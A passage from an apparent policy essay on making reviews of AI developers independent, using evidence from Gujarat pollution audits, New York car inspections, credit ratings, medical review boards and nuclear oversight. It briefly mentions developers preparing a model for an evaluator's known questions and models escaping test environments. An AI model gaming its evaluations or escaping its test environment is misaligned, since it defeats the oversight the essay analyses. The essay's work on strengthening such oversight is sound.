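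The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap a few extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This matches how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

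So honest reports changed the plants' behaviour where the plants' operators had reason to fear the reader. An honest evaluation of an AI model may have much less effect if its only reader is the manager who wants to release the model.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in the group got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another, because without re-checks a plant could still bribe an auditor it cannot dismiss, and without random assignment it could still look for a lenient one. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not assign it separately. They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive".

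Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, so even METR, which takes no payment, needs an invitation to return.

### When the company under review can choose another reviewer

Competition among reviewers is separate from competition among the companies they review. Two AI developers may race each other while a single government institute tests both. Conversely, a developer with no rivals may choose among ten auditors who all want its business, and an auditor who objects to a model may then lose the contract to one who would not.

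Private garages that inspect cars in New York State face this pressure. They test whether a car's emission controls are working, and the owner of a car that fails has to repair it or find a garage that will pass it. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A regular customer can be worth far more in repairs than the fee for a test.

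In total, 93% of cars passed. Each additional competing garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after accounting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. One more competitor would therefore mean about 90 more passes in 100,000 tests, or slightly more than 1% of the roughly 7,000 cars that would otherwise fail. Leniency rose with each competitor up to the sixth, but by less each time.

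Bennett and colleagues tested whether garages in crowded areas might pass more cars for a reason other than competition for customers, such as mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours. They looked at 442 facilities that seemed to test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a telephone company. These facilities have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also made little difference to tests of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. It increased leniency more at new garages, which have few regular customers, than at established ones.

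Passing a car that should fail is illegal in New York, and in 2010 officials audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. But these penalties affected fewer than 2% of garages, and many of the others evidently thought breaking the law was worth the risk.

The evidence from credit ratings is more disputed. A company that issues bonds pays agencies to rate how likely it is to repay them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, which let Becker and Milbourn (2011) compare, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, how the two older agencies behaved with more and less competition.

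Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched investors' view of the bonds less closely. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

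Becker and Milbourn found that a company's accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so Fitch does not seem to have grown mainly where defaults are hard to predict. However, a 2015 paper by Bae, Kang and Wang in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis* found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. It is therefore less certain that competition corrupted the ratings than that it corrupted the car inspections.

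If Becker and Milbourn are right, companies switching to a more lenient agency can hardly be the whole explanation for weaker rating standards, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every bond that Fitch did. Another possible explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects that reputation to bring in high profits for years. A new competitor reduces those future profits, so the agency has less to lose if its reputation suffers. Adding more AI evaluators could weaken their standards in the same way, even if every developer had to use all of them.

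#### Commercial boards in medical research

Medical researchers in the United States increasingly use independent review boards, which belong to no hospital or university and charge for their work. According to GAO, these boards reviewed 25% of studies of experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, though the pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by slowing research at universities. In 2021, two groups backed by private equity investors, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the studies that went to independent boards.

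Independent boards are attractive partly because they are fast. Four of them told GAO that they took about a week to give a study its first review, whereas three boards attached to hospitals, universities or similar institutions took three to eight weeks. The sample is too small to represent boards in general, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Independent boards may be faster because they often meet every week and pay their members, while many hospital and university boards rely on volunteers with other jobs. But three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client.

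In an undercover test reported in 2009, GAO asked three independent commercial boards to review a study of a medical device that did not exist. One approved it and later closed. GAO did not run the same test on university boards, so the result does not show that commercial boards are worse. Some university board members also have conflicts of interest through ties to industry. In a 2015 survey by Campbell and colleagues, which GAO cites, a quarter of the academic board members who reported a conflict had voted on a study it affected.

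Neither of the two federal agencies that oversee the boards has assessed how well the boards' reviews protect patients. So after almost fifty years of compulsory review, nobody can say whether the growth of commercial boards has made patients less safe. AI auditing could end up in the same position, with many audits and no evidence about which ones prevent harm.

The White House Accord lets each signatory pick its own auditor. If the companies planning SAFA accredit a group of auditors, they could assign them in rotation or at random to stop developers from choosing the most agreeable one. Accreditation alone would not prevent this, since New York's garages and Gujarat's auditors were licensed and their clients could still choose lenient ones.

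### The power to hold back work or money

A hospital's ethics board can refuse a study outright. Researchers have not isolated the effect of this power because almost every such board has it, leaving no comparable group without it.

Control over money is a milder version of the same power. Stanford's board, the Ethics and Society Review, could not forbid a project, but researchers had to complete its review before they could receive their grants. All the researchers who answered the board's survey were willing to submit future projects to it, and they often credited it with influencing their designs. They may have been polite because their grants depended on its review.

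If a launch goes ahead unless a panel objects in time, a slow or overworked panel misses its chance to object. Withholding the money until the panel has finished makes delay a problem for the project team instead, so the team has a reason to answer the panel's questions quickly. An AI company could copy this by releasing the computing power for a large training run in stages, each after a review. A manager could still overrule the panel, but would have to do so openly, whereas today a manager can often just wait for the launch date.

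Stanford's grant programme had an easier task than a company would, because it was not competing with other funders to award money first. A company that withholds computing power from its own researchers loses time to its rivals.

### Time and information

American drug approvals offer a rough test of how deadlines affect review. Under a 1992 law, the Food and Drug Administration works to target dates for its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, and some left the market because of them. Agency officials disputed some of the data, and drugs that take until the deadline may be harder to judge. But if the finding is correct, a deadline can damage even a review by a powerful public agency that no company can dismiss.

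AI companies could protect reviewers from pressure to meet launch dates by setting a minimum length for each review, counted from the day the reviewers receive the finished model. A late model would then delay the launch instead of shortening the review.

Reviewers also need information that the company has not arranged. In Gujarat, auditors made appointments under both systems, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit. The colleges that re-measured the pollution arrived unannounced. An AI developer that knows an evaluator's questions in advance can similarly prepare its model, so AVERI hid its questions from Google.

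The New York tests suggest that reviewers are also less likely to yield to pressure when a test leaves little to their judgement. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer just before the test, but the computer then needs time on the road to repeat its self-checks. New York let cars from 2000 or earlier pass with two checks unfinished but allowed newer cars only one, which made cheating on the newer cars harder. Bennett and colleagues found that competition increased leniency more for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate. By the same reasoning, a developer would find it harder to influence a count of how often a model broke out of its test environment than an opinion that the model is "acceptably safe".

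### Publication

If outsiders can read a review, managers should find it harder to ignore, but there is less evidence for this than one might expect. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie estimated in 2003 that this had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, and their result became a standard argument for publishing inspection results. But in 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California shortly before the grades appeared. When they applied the same method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found a similar fall.

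Publication can still be useful for AI, but a good report may change little if its readers cannot act on it. A diner can go to another restaurant, but the victim of a cyberattack has no such choice. In Gujarat, the audit reports went only to the plant and the regulator, but that was enough because the regulator could cut off the plant's electricity.

### Penalties

Two industries responded to disasters by promising to supervise themselves, with very different results. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. American chemical companies later adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow common codes for safety and pollution. In the programme's early years, no outsider checked whether they did, and the trade association did not expel members who fell short.

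*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with those of other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than the others and, if anything, improved more slowly. It also found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. The trade association that ran the program later required its members to obtain outside certification.

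Within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that the operators took the inspections seriously because another accident anywhere could have ruined all of them. The chief executives also learned in private meetings how their plants compared.

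Besides embarrassment, the peers could rely on pressure from the operators' insurer, which took the inspections into account, and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute had criticised management for years with little effect. In 1987, the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives soon left. The institute's complaints seem to have carried much more weight after the commission acted.

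Rees' account is a case study, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from peer oversight. Still, the contrast with Responsible Care fits Han and colleagues' model, in which pledges hold when cheating is penalized. The institute also kept its reports confidential, which may have made operators more open with inspectors.

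In the 1980s, most nuclear operators were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a visiting inspector did not work for a rival. This limits the comparison with AI companies, but the comparison became closer when states opened their electricity markets to competition and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety at those reactors then improved. One likely reason is that a reactor with safety problems often has to shut down, and it earns nothing while it is shut. Commercial pressure did not weaken safety where a regulator could shut down a plant and an unsafe plant lost money.

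An accident at one AI developer could also bring restrictions on all of them, so they have some of the same motive as nuclear operators to watch one another. But they have no insurer that bases premiums on peer inspections, and no regulator that closes a laboratory when its managers ignore those inspections.

### Proposals for AI ethics boards

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2024), divide the design of such a board into five questions: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. They describe options and their drawbacks but do not recommend one design for every company. For example, a board that advises on research needs different members from one that approves releases.

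A review board's legal form can settle who appoints and pays its members. Managers can dissolve a board that is a committee of the company, as Google did with its advisory council. If the board is a separate organisation with its own money, they can stop cooperating with it but cannot close it. Meta chose this separate form for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019, the company put $130 million into a trust to fund the board, and it promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts. The board's advice on general policy does not bind Meta.

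No AI developer appears to have given a separate body like Meta's Oversight Board authority over its releases. A wrong decision about one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas a month's delay to a leading model could cost a developer billions. Meta decides whether to add money to the trust that funds the board when the first sum runs out, so members who hope to continue still have a reason to please the company.

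The same difficulty affects every voluntary feature. A developer can sign a contract that gives up its power over one review or for a fixed number of years, and premise 3 is false for that period. When the contract ends, the managers regain their choice. Longer contracts, with renewal dates that do not fall just before a launch, would give more protection. Someone must also be able to enforce the contract. If the developer and the board are the only parties, and the developer pays the board's legal costs, a breach may have no consequences.

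A review body's strength also depends on who its members are and who appoints them. Axon's board shows that respected outsiders may resign when a company ignores them, so the public at least learns that something is wrong. But a company that expects this can appoint people who are less likely to resign. Letting a university, a professional society or a court fill the seats would remove that option. A professional society might also choose badly, but it would not be choosing people to review its own products.

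### Doubts about applying this to AI

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models and only a handful of companies build them. Random assignment could still work with small numbers. Suppose a standards body draws one of three evaluators at random for each developer every year. An evaluator then has a one in three chance of returning to the same developer, and a lenient report does not improve that chance.

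Such draws would expose each developer's secrets to more evaluators. After five years, the chance that a particular evaluator has worked inside a particular developer would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. Developers that worry about leaks would object, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both already accepted METR as an evaluator.

A reviewer with few clients also depends more on each one. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so if it had 15 that all paid the same, losing one would cost it about 7% of its income. An evaluator with three equal clients would lose a third. Even a large consulting firm that can afford to lose any single client may still give in to pressure from one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, and still approved accounts that concealed much of Enron's debt. The partners who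 handled the Enron account depended on it far more than the firm did.

Having few evaluators might also help. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputation, and the credit-rating study also suggests this. But they add that in recent American history, even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without a regulator's oversight.

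The most serious difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure the harm an AI model might do. The re-checks in Gujarat worked because two people who measure the same waste water should get nearly the same number. But two competent evaluators can test the same AI model in different situations and reach different conclusions, as OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check could reward evaluators for copying one another's methods, including any mistakes.

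Re-checks would work for tests that another team can repeat exactly, such as measuring the share of attempts in which a model breaks a specified rule. They would not settle whether a company should build a product at all. Investors can compare credit ratings with defaults a few years later, but a developer whose model might cause a rare catastrophe could go decades without learning whether its reviewers were right. Near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment, could provide a partial record if companies had to report all of them.

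The table lists the AI arrangements that had each feature in December 2026.

| Feature | Strength of evidence | AI arrangements that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the developer appoints the reviewer | Strong for the whole package in Gujarat, unknown for this part alone | Government institutes, though developers decide how much access to give them |
| Somebody other than the developer pays | As above | METR's risk assessments, apart from free use of models; government institutes |
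| The developer cannot switch to a more lenient reviewer | Fairly strong from car inspections, disputed for credit ratings | Stanford's board, for researchers who want that grant; no leading company |
| A second reviewer re-checks a random sample | As for appointment | None as a regular practice |
| The reviewer can hold back work or money | Weak, mostly from a survey at Stanford | Stanford's board, for grants; Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, for some decisions that rely on marginal risk |
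| The review has a guaranteed minimum time | Suggestive, from disputed data on drug approvals | Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a much more powerful model to build the next one |
| The reviewer has independent access to information | Indirect, from unannounced checks and tests that are hard to manipulate | METR at Anthropic; more narrowly, the assessors at OpenAI |
| The reviewer can publish | Disputed, from restaurant grades | METR at Anthropic; after redaction, most of the assessors at OpenAI |
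| Ignoring the review brings a penalty | Moderate, from comparing the chemical and nuclear industries | No fixed penalty in any voluntary arrangement; possible legal action over broken public promises |
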